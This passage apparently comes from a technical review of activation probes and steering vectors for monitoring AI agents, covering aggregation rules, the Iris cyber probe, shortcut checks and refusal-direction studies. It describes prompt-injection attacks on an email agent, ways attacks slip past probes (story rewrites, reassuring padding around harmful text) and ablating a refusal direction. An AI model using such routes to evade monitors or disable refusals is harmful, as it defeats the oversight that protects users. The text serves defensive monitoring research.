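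The averages may still contain information about the attack despite these results. In the 10,000-token example, the mean of −0.994 is slightly higher than the −1 of a clean session, but a threshold set on short prompts would miss the difference. Kramár and colleagues report error rates at fixed thresholds, so their figures for long prompts reflect both a weaker signal and a misplaced threshold, and an operator would face both problems.

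A better aggregation rule does not help much with disguised attacks. The rolling design missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it did not test whether the probes could flag an agent partway through its work.

### When the evidence is spread over the text

McKenzie and colleagues reached a different ranking. They compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical emergencies, in texts of at most 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best. Using the last token alone consistently did poorly. The two rules based on a maximum were competitive on only one dataset, which contained conversations between doctors and patients.

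The length of the texts explains part of the difference from the Gemini results, because averaging over 4,000 tokens dilutes a signal much less than averaging over 900,000. The label also matters, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while a maximum depends only on the most alarming word. McKenzie and colleagues found that even their attention probe classified a question about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

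Their examples also show how averaging can hide harm. A request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people scored lower than the harmful part would suggest. In a prompt about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" scored high, but the attention weights were highest on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. An attacker could exploit both patterns by surrounding a harmful instruction with reassuring text.

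An agent's harmful action is usually closer to the Barcelona case than to a medical conversation, since a few tokens name the tool and the recipient while the rest of the session may be routine. This favours taking the maximum over short windows. However, McKenzie and colleagues found that the simpler mean did best with few training examples, because attention and softmax weighting needed more data to reach their best results. A designer with few harmful runs could train a probe on the mean over short passages and apply it to each passage in turn.

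### Following the score through the reasoning

A monitor can also combine readings from the long reasoning that a model writes before its reply. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on potentially harmful prompts. They used the hidden states of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final reply would be harmful.

Their probe converts each hidden state into a new vector y, and then keeps the highest value so far of each entry:

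y_max(t) = entry-by-entry maximum of y(1), …, y(t)

A linear classifier takes y_max(t) as input. Its score can fall, unlike a running maximum of scores, because a new high in an entry with a negative weight lowers the score. The probe does this at several layers and combines the results.

The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the seven models, for probes trained on four kinds of data. One kind was the model's own reasoning, labelled by how the model then replied. The other three were texts from existing datasets, labelled by whether the text itself was harmful.

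| Training data | Last token | Average of all tokens | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.720 | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| The model's own reasoning only | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |

Combining readings from many tokens beat reading only the last token for all 28 pairings of model and training data. But much of the last-token probe's disadvantage comes from a mismatch between training and use. In the existing datasets, the last token comes at the end of a message or a template, so a probe trained on them has never been trained on the end of a chain of reasoning. Training on the model's own reasoning halved the gap between the two methods, from about 0.20 to 0.10.

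The difference between the average and the maximum is too small to settle which is better here. The conference abstract of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which covers only four models, describes average pooling as near-random, but the current version puts it within about 0.01 of the maximum. The maximum still has a practical advantage because it responds to new evidence throughout the reasoning, whereas after 5,000 tokens, one more token can hardly move a running average.

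#### Using the shape of the trajectory

A probe's trajectory is the sequence of its scores from the first token to the last. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarised each trajectory with statistics such as its average, slope, final value and how often it crossed its average. A second classifier then used these statistics to predict the reply.

The second classifier helped most when the original probe did badly. In 34 of 112 combinations of model, training set and test set, the original single-score probe had an AUROC below 0.70, and using the trajectory raised the AUROC by an average of 0.217. When the original probe did well, there was little or no gain.

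Some of these improvements may come from correcting a badly calibrated probe. One probe had an AUROC of 0.307 on an unfamiliar dataset, and reversing its scores would have raised that to 0.693. A second classifier trained on the new dataset could learn this reversal from a few examples, but it reached 0.933, so the trajectory also contained information that reversing the scores would have missed.

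The statistics that best predicted harmful replies described where the score's trajectory ended, such as its final value compared with its highest. A score that rises while the model reads a harmful request and then falls during the reasoning often precedes a refusal. These statistics could help a monitor distinguish a model that has only read a harmful request from one that is committed to fulfilling it, because the score may reach the same maximum in both cases but end differently.

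The results so far are weak evidence that it does. Probes trained on a template asking whether a text was harmful averaged 0.921 with the maximum, although their labels contained nothing about the model's replies, so a probe can pass much of this test by recognising harmful text. The harder cases are those where the reasoning looks safe and the reply is harmful, or the reverse. Both the single score and the trajectory detected only about 40% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. The trajectory did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

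### A probe with a memory

The largest test on agents comes from Reflection AI. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues published the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors the company's 501-billion-parameter model Beam for cyber misuse. At every token, the probe reduces the 5,120-number state entering layer 26 to 64 features and uses them to update a recurrent state of 128 numbers. It computes the score from that recurrent state.

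The training data contained 52,387 conversations, with about 2.1 billion tokens in total. Some came from real use and outside suppliers, and others from an automated attacker that tried to get models to do harmful work with real or simulated tools.

#### Labels for parts of a conversation

Alfano and colleagues used a language model to divide the conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. They then used a fixed series of policy questions to label each chunk harmful or harmless, leaving it unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks, of which 233,735 were harmful.

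One chunk may cover both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that led to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct. If the label covered only the tokens of the call, training would penalise the probe for the early alarm that an operator wants.

The label applies to the whole chunk, but the probe scores every token, so training needs a rule for sharing the label out. With s(t) as the raw score and y as the chunk's label, the penalty for a chunk is

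sum of a(t) × penalty(s(t), y), where a(t) is proportional to e^(s(t)/0.1)

Each token's penalty is the usual one for a linear probe. The weights a(t) add up to 1 and fall almost entirely on the highest-scoring tokens. For example, tokens with scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 0 would get weights of 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero. In a harmful chunk, one or a few high scores are enough to keep the penalty small. In a harmless chunk, training pushes down the highest score, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

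#### Detection results

The test set had 6,282 conversations, or traces, with 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds so that each method flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in separate validation data. They compared six ways of using earlier tokens and also gave the language model Kimi K3 each chunk with the text before it.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | Partial AUROC, chunks | Partial AUROC, traces |
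|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (recurrent state) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Mamba-2 (another recurrent design) | 93.3% | 12.1% | 0.878 | 0.947 |
| Attention to recent tokens, plus a recurrent state | 94.2% | 13.2% | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Full self-attention | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Current token only | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention weighting with a fixed q | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 0.930 |
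| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 | 0.910 |

Partial AUROC considers only false positive rates up to 10%, and is scaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A partial AUROC of P corresponds to an average recall over that range of

0.05 + 0.95 × (2P − 1)

This works out at 78% for Iris and 58% for Kimi K3.

The gap between 93.1% and 72.7% somewhat overstates the probe's advantage. Both methods had the same limit on flagged traces, but Iris flagged more of the harmless chunks. Kimi K3 was also given a written policy and one call per chunk, while Iris was trained on a million labels based on the same policy. Iris caught 94.1% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so the main advantage of Iris was in locating the harm within a trace.

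Among the probes, memory also helped most with locating harm. Attention with a fixed query did worst, probably because it averages over the whole conversation so far. An earlier harmful request still affects that average while the model gives a harmless answer, whereas a recurrent state can drop the request. However, with only 10,000 labelled chunks, Iris did no better than the probe that used the current token alone. Memory helped when there was more data, so a small project has less reason to use it.

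Most of the false alarms were in traces that contained harm elsewhere. Iris flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful traces, but only 0.8% of the chunks in traces with no harm. The researchers inspected some of the flagged chunks, and many appeared to contain harm that the labelling had missed.

Iris also flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which ran up to about a million tokens, compared with 0.65% for the current-token probe and 1.62% for fixed-q attention. All the methods became worse at detecting harmful chunks later in a conversation, but only 29 conversations in that comparison reached 128,000 tokens.

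#### Chunk labels and trace labels

To measure the effect of the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes with the same recurrent design. One learned from a label on every chunk, and the other from a single label for the whole trace, which said whether it contained any harm. These are the partial AUROCs for one pair:

| Training labels | User requests | Model's actions and replies | Whole traces |
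|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

For requests, the scores of 0.900 and 0.641 correspond to average recalls of 81% and 32%. The order reversed for whole traces, where the probe trained on trace labels did slightly better. Both results held at all three learning rates tested.

Training on trace labels does not teach a probe to score a refusal lower than the harmful request before it, because the whole trace is labeled harmful. Trace labels take less work to produce and are enough for a monitor that decides after a session whether to review an account, but a monitor that decides whether to hold the next tool call needs chunk labels. Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues use one label per text, so their results are little evidence of how well their probes would locate a harmful step.

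#### When the first alarm came

For each of the 2,828 harmful test traces, Alfano and colleagues compared the position of the first alarm with that of the first harmful chunk:

| First alarm | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

Two thirds of the traces therefore had an alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk. In more than a quarter, the alarm came only after a complete harmful chunk, by which time an agent could already have run its first harmful tool call.

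These figures do not measure how long before an action an alarm comes. If the first harmful chunk is the user's request, even a slightly late alarm could come before any tool call. If the chunk contains a tool call, an alarm within it could come during the reasoning or on the call's last token. An alarm before the first harmful chunk could be an early warning, a probe error or a labeling error.

Other results suggest that many alarms respond to the request. The security company Gray Swan had attacked Beam 15,507 times and succeeded 1,282 times. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, Iris flagged 1,171 before the model's answer began and another 24 during the answer. Blocking the flagged attacks would have cut the success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%, although the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. This result is valuable for stopping misuse, where the user's request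 is itself harmful, but it is weaker evidence about agents that receive an innocent request and then follow a planted instruction.

### Choosing a rule for an agent

For the email agent, a designer could use a different rule for each stage. An attacker's instruction may be only a few dozen tokens in a long inbox, so the exposure probe should take the maximum score over short windows and reset it for each tool result. The commitment probe could average its last few sentence-end scores, so its output would fall if the model decides to ignore the instruction. No published experiment has tested this combination on agents with commitment labels.

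A recurrent state could replace both rules if the designer had at least tens of thousands of labelled chunks. With a few hundred harmful runs, a fixed rule is safer because it adds no weights to train.

The designer should use the same rule for combining readings when training the probe and when running it. The attention probe that switched to MultiMax after training flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the one that used MultiMax throughout. The validation data should also include harmless sessions of the length the agent will have when deployed, since a threshold that works at 1,000 tokens may fail at 100,000.

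## Checking that a probe reads the coming action

A probe can have a high AUROC because it reads something that merely accompanies harm. Suppose the email agent's inbox contains a planted instruction in every harmful run and in none of the harmless ones. The harmful runs also have longer inboxes, contain more commands and end more often in a call to send_email. Training favours any direction that separates the two groups, and inbox length may be easier to read than the agent's decision. Held-out runs from the same benchmark don't reveal the problem, because inboxes are longer in the harmful runs there too.

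Sinha cites an extreme case from Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), who found a direction that separated their constructed examples perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The direction then flagged none of 143 contexts before the assistant's turn and none of 342 with a prefilled reply, although the model went on to act unsafely.

This table lists some checks for such shortcuts. Researchers should run these checks on data that was not used to choose the layer. None of them covers a model or an attacker that is trying to defeat the monitor.

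| What the probe may be reading | Check | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Length, position, formatting or topic | Matched controls | Replace the planted instruction with a harmless notice of the same length |
| The fact that a tool call is coming | Harmless calls to the same tool | Compare forwarding the invoices with sending an email the user asked for |
| Nothing useful, if one answer is usually right | Majority baseline | Compare with a monitor that calls every step harmless |
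| Features of the training conditions | New conditions | Test on kinds of attack that are absent from training |
| Words that a cheaper classifier could use | Text-only classifier | Train a word-frequency classifier on the same runs |

### Matched controls

A matched control is a harmless example that resembles a harmful one in everything except the property the probe should detect. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) built such controls for an agent that browses the web using screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and injected an instruction into one step of each session. The instruction appeared as a banner on the screenshot, as text in the page's accessibility tree (a text description of the page's elements), or as text returned by a tool. They trained a separate linear probe for each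 version on 48 sessions and tested it on 20.

The banner probe separated steps with a malicious banner from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998. Li and colleagues then drew other banners on the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colour, and scored them with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
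| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe would flag almost any banner with text in it, and it could not distinguish a malicious banner from gibberish. It was better at distinguishing malicious banners from harmless instructions, scoring the malicious banner higher in 18 of 20 pairs, so the meaning of the text may have had some effect on its scores.

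With only 20 banners of each kind, the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate effect is still possible. The scrambled banners also keep the attack's punctuation and capital letters, and the harmless instructions came from a pool of only five. Li and colleagues therefore do not claim that the probe ignores content or that the result extends to other models and benchmarks. Their labels record whether an injection was present, not whether the agent obeyed it.

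A loosely matched control can give false reassurance. Li and colleagues first planned to use a harmless banner that differed from the malicious one in colour, length and style. This harmless banner scored only 0.537, which made the probe look specific to malicious banners.

On text injections, the probes scored 0.705 for the accessibility tree and 0.771 for tool results. A classifier scored 1.000 on both using just the step's number, the number of steps in the session, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step. The last of these guarantees a perfect score, because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. The test is therefore flawed, and the classifier could not be used as a detector because a deployed monitor has no clean version to compare with. When Li and colleagues compared the injections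 with harmless text of about the same length, the probes scored 0.355 and 0.362, so they usually ranked the harmless text higher.

#### Position and formatting

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar problem in six text agents, using measurements available to a deployed monitor. They trained probes on AgentDojo runs using the method of Dong and colleagues, which takes its harmless examples from other moments in the attacked runs. These examples therefore come at different points in the conversation and usually follow shorter tool results.

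On new tasks in familiar applications, a classifier that used seven numbers about position and length, and nothing from the model, had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, while the probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The exposure results of Dong and colleagues may therefore depend heavily on position and length.

Kale and Vishwanath then built harder cases for each attack. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. They also tried harmless instructions meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows the median share of cases that the probes flagged in familiar applications, at a threshold of 0.5.

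| Case | Standard training | Matched controls added to training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% |

False alarms fell because of the training data. Clean twins and look-alikes each removed a different shortcut. With the same classifier, adding only the twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only the look-alikes cut the share of look-alikes flagged from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. Clean steps from other points in the conversation helped less than twins, so matching the position mattered.

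In applications that were absent from training, the probe trained with matched controls flagged only 6% of clean twins, but it also flagged only 58% of attacks without formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

A probe can rely on the shortcut without this showing up in tests at a strict threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary tool results, the probe trained with matched controls caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gain came from a better classifier, which caught 91% with the standard data. The matched controls mainly reduced false alarms on unusual harmless text, lowering the share of look-alikes flagged from 22% to 2%.

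These labels show whether the agent was exposed to an attack. To test for commitment, a matched control would also have to include the attack and differ only in what the agent does. A researcher could write slight variations of one planted instruction and pair a version the agent follows with one it ignores.

#### Topic

Harmful requests also tend to concern different topics from harmless ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) collected 450 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair are on the same topic, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained a simple probe on each of five models, using ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, and tested it without retraining on the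 main set of 70 pairs.

The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary requests but 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a common test for false alarms, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

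The probes still ranked the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. A probe can rank pairs correctly and still have a useless threshold, because scores can differ more between topics than within a pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.8 on one topic, and 0.5 and 0.4 on another. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one at 0.8.

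When Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested. The hidden states contained the distinction, but the original training data had not required the probe to use it. These labels all describe requests, so the result does not show that a probe can predict actions.

### Tool use as such

A harmful tool call is still a tool call, and a probe may respond only to the fact that one is coming. Suppose a test contains 50 steps before harmful calls, 50 before harmless calls and 450 before plain replies. A score that perfectly detected coming calls, and knew nothing about harm, would rank the harmful steps above all 450 plain replies and tie with the 50 harmless calls. Its AUROC would be

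(450 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.95

If the researcher compared the harmful calls with only the harmless calls, it would drop to 0.5.

Hidden states contain the kind of signal that could produce this shortcut. Sun and colleagues trained probes on 900 tasks, with no attacker present, to predict whether a task needed a tool. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 test tasks, which included arithmetic, factual questions and tracing the steps of a program. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these scores, because the AUROC was still between 0.831 and 0.956 within each of the three difficulty levels.

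Their label marks whether a task needs a tool, not whether the model is about to call one. The probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted the calls themselves, so they are more direct evidence. Sinha warns that a probe trained on attacked and clean cases may respond to a coming tool call or the application in use instead of the attack.

A probe trained on commitment labels can still use this shortcut, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction has to call a tool, while one that resists may only answer the user. The harmless group therefore needs runs in which the agent calls the same tool for a legitimate reason. If the email agent calls send_email in all its harmful runs, the researcher should add tasks in which the user wants an email sent, and separately report the AUROC among send_email calls.

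### The majority baseline

When most steps are harmless, a monitor can be right most of the time without detecting anything. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. Their probes used features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. For the model GPT-OSS 20B, they report an accuracy of 90.3% on 987 test steps:

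| True risk | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 | 876 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 | 42 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 | 69 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal, so the accuracy is

(818 + 24 + 49) / 987 = 891 / 987 = 90.3%

A monitor that always answered "low" would be right in 876 cases, or 88.8%. The probe made only 15 fewer mistakes than such a monitor would. On Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding figures were 88.5% and 86.7%.

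But accuracy also understates the probe's performance. A monitor that always answered "low" would catch none of the 69 high-risk calls, whereas the probe caught 49, a recall of 71%. It wrongly labelled only 20 of the other 918 steps as high risk, a false positive rate of 2.2%. For a rare harm, recall and the false positive rate describe a monitor much better than accuracy.

Accounting for the baseline can also reverse which of two probes looks better. Another of Tatsat and Shater's probes predicted whether a tool was needed at all, with an accuracy of only 75.3%. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 51.5% of the time, so this probe improved on its baseline by 23.8 percentage points. The risk probe improved on its baseline by 1.5 points.

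The risk labels are based on keywords in the next call recorded in the dataset, not on what the monitored model did. In a replay, GPT-OSS made no call at 34% of the steps where the dataset required one. The high-risk level includes logging in, and several of the most predictive features concerned passwords and accounts, so the probe may have recognised the topic of the conversation rather than the coming action. To test this, a researcher would need conversations about passwords, some leading to low-risk calls and others to high-risk calls.

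### Changed conditions

A probe may depend on features that hold only in its training conditions. For example, Bhandari and Lingthep trained a probe for incorrect tool calls only on runs without attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, its AUROC was between 0.695 and 0.731 without attacks and under two kinds of attack. Under a third kind, called system override, it fell to 0.431, so the probe ranked correct calls as more suspicious than incorrect ones slightly more often than the reverse.

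The model's uncertainty about the tokens of the call, measured by entropy, was a much more stable predictor, with an AUROC between 0.736 and 0.763 in all four conditions. Under system override, it scored 0.758, and a measure of how often four sampled answers agreed scored 0.730. The probe therefore failed on cases that were still predictable from these other measures, though only after the model had written the call.

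The probes for the two other models also did worst under system override, but the drop was smaller, with AUROCs of 0.575 and 0.621. Only the differences for Qwen2.5-14B under this attack were statistically significant. Bhandari and Lingthep don't know what caused the fall, and they warn against applying the result to agent safety.

A probe can still work under new conditions. Yeats and colleagues' probes often detected kinds of mistaken calls that were absent from their training data, although these tests included no attacks.

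A probe's threshold may fail under new conditions even when its ranking holds up. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe requests in four model families. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench, because the probes scored them lower. The researcher should therefore set the threshold before testing under new conditions and report recall and false positives separately for each condition. Averaging over all four conditions would have hidden most of the failure that Bhandari and Lingthep found.

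### Classifiers that read only the text

If a word-frequency classifier predicts the action as well as the probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that it reads anything more than the words. Sinha's text classifier, for example, matched the commitment probe on Qwen. The comparison is fair only if both classifiers are trained on the same examples and evaluated on the same test set.

The advantage of probes over text classifiers differs by task. On XSTest, probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text classifier in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* scored 0.728. The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. On the same-topic pairs, Schwarz found that a word-frequency classifier trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, and that adding hidden states to the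 text gave no improvement.

Kale and Vishwanath found that a word-frequency classifier separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as their probe, as measured by AUROC, but its threshold transferred less well to new applications. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, while the text classifier caught 38%. When they set the thresholds on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. The probe was therefore more useful to an operator who could not recalibrate.

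A word-frequency classifier is also a weak baseline, because a language model can make much better use of the same text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave a language model the transcript of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict how that behaviour would change if the prompt were different. Some versions of the predictor could also use tools that interpret the other model's hidden states. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* that this access to the hidden states did not improve the predictions.

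### Original and repeated computations

A probe could beat a text classifier for two reasons. The model may have turned the text into a more useful form, or the hidden states may contain traces of how the model reached its decision in that run. Oldfield and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They had the same model process a slightly changed version of each conversation, then trained a monitor on the new states to predict what the model had done in the original run.

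In one task, the model judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. In the other, an agent retrieved a proposed code change and decided whether to accept it. The tool result included a planted note saying that a human had already approved the change. Oldfield and colleagues kept only the cases where the model gave the answer that the hint or note suggested. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or note, which they checked by running the model with and without it. Every case contained a hint or note, so a monitor could not succeed by detecting that one was present.

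Their monitor is a small set of adjustments to the model's weights that switches on after the conversation ends. The adjusted model can attend to the states of the whole conversation, at every layer, and answers yes or no. This avoids the problem of choosing a single layer or token. Oldfield and colleagues trained a separate monitor on each version of the conversation, with these AUROCs:

| What the monitor reads | Hint task, four models | Code task, Qwen3-14B | Code task, Gemma-4-12B |
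|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Same conversation, with a note that it is a replay | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Same text, placed in a single user message | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Only the model's confidence in its answer | 0.92–0.96 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The original states scored highest of the four versions for every model, but only by 0.004 to 0.014 over the strongest altered version. For one model on the hint task, the 95% interval for this difference included zero. Paraphrasing lowered scores more on the hint task, by 0.067 to 0.102. The single-message version of the code task also left out the agent's initial tool instructions, so the missing text may explain part of its lower score.

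This experiment shows that most of the useful information can be recovered by having the model read the conversation again, which is unsurprising because similar text produces similar states. It does not show that a text classifier would have done as well, because the altered versions still gave the monitor hidden states from the same model.

The original states helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed the label. In these cases, the wording affected what the model would have answered without the hint, so the general meaning of the conversation was not enough to predict that answer. The model's confidence in its answer did well overall on the hint task, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower in these cases than in the others.

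In the main experiment, the monitor read the conversation after the model had answered. Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on conversations without the hint to predict whether adding it would change the answer. The original states again gave the best predictions when tested on Qwen3-14B. This task is closer to what a runtime monitor has to do, but the model chose between two one-token answers and did not reason first. The equivalent test for an agent would use pairs of prompts where a small change in wording decides whether the agent makes the harmful call.

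## How steering studies choose where to intervene

A probe can pass all these checks and still show only that the hidden states contain information about the coming action. To test whether a direction in those states affects the action, researchers change the states along that direction, which is called steering, and observe what the model does. They have to choose a layer and a token position twice, first for collecting the states that define the direction and then for changing states while the model runs.

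### Building a steering vector

Suppose a researcher wants the email agent to ignore planted instructions. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Collect runs in which the agent forwarded the invoices, and runs in which it read the same instruction and ignored it.
2. Save the hidden state from each run at one layer and one token position, such as layer 16 at the last token before the reply.
3. Average the states in each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference, d, is the steering vector.
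4. Run the agent on new emails and add a multiple of d to the states at the chosen layer and tokens.

In symbols, with μ for an average and an arrow for replacing the old value with a new one:

d = μ(followed) − μ(ignored)

h ← h + α·d

A positive α pushes the agent towards following the instruction, and a negative α pushes it away.

Researchers can also remove a direction. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, scale d to length 1 and then subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

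u = d / ‖d‖

h ← h − λ(h·u)u

With λ = 1, nothing of the state remains along u. A larger λ pushes the state past zero to the other side.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average state is (4, 5) for runs that followed the instruction and (1, 1) for runs that ignored it, then the difference is d = (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). For a new state h = (2, 1), adding −0.5·d gives (0.5, −1). Removing the direction means subtracting (h·u)u, which is 2u here, and gives (0.8, −0.6).

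Addition moves every state by the same amount, whereas removal subtracts each state's own component along u. Removal does not necessarily restore a normal state. In this example, it sets every state's component along u to 0, but the runs that ignored the instruction average 1.4.

Directions differ in length, so the same steering strength α can move the hidden state a little for one direction and a lot for another. Bajwa and Poesio therefore scaled each direction so that α = 1 moves the average state without the behaviour onto the average state with it. They tested strengths from −2 to 2.

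### Choosing a layer and position by effect

The most direct way to choose where to steer is to try every combination of layer, position and strength. For each combination, the researcher steers the model on validation prompts and measures how often the behaviour changes. They also steer it on ordinary tasks, discard the settings that hurt performance, and test the best remaining setting on new prompts. With 32 layers, five positions and five strengths, the researcher has to generate and grade 800 sets of replies, which is far more work than training and testing a probe at every layer.

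The damage check matters because strong steering can garble a model's text. An agent that writes garbled text rarely completes a harmful call, so a researcher who counted only harmful calls might choose a setting that breaks the agent. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) counts steering as successful only if the reply shows the intended behaviour and is still readable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures how much steering changes the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts.

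### Methods from 2023 and 2024

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It chose the layer and steering strength by testing their effects, and found that middle layers worked best.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to choose where to steer a model toward more truthful answers. They trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head (one of several units in each layer's attention part) to tell true answers from false ones. They then steered only the heads whose probes were most accurate on validation data. The probes were useful for choosing heads, but their weights gave a worse steering direction. By Bajwa and Poesio's account, the study compared three directions, and the difference between a head's average outputs for true and false answers worked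 clearly better than the probe's weights.

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, chose the layer by its effect on behaviour. They used hundreds of multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other did not. They read the state at the letter of each answer, averaged the differences between paired answers, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of what is specific to individual questions.

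Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched over token positions as well as layers. For each formatting token between the user's instruction and the reply, at each layer, they subtracted the average state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers.

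The first two conditions test the direction both ways, and the third checks for damage. Removing the selected direction from every layer and token stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Later studies, which Rodríguez and colleagues review, found that refusal involves several directions, so the search found an effective direction but not the only one.

### Before or after the behaviour appears

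In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to character traits such as sycophancy. They prompted a model to show a trait or to avoid it, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each reply, and took the difference between the averages for the two sets of replies. For each trait, they chose the layer where steering worked best.

They also used the vectors to forecast a trait before the model replied. The projection of the last prompt token's hidden state onto the vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the reply showed. Most of this correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, such as those that encouraged the trait and those that discouraged it, and it was weaker among prompts of the same kind. A monitor that used such a vector could therefore, like an exposure probe, respond more to the instruction than to what the model will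 do with it.

Chen and colleagues found that states from the reply gave better steering vectors than states from the prompt. Ye and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a broader comparison. They tried to make three models mention one of 11 things (such as coffee), adopt one of seven styles, refuse, or answer nonsensically, and varied only the states used to build the vector. The table shows average success across the four kinds of task and the three models.

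| Text the model read | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

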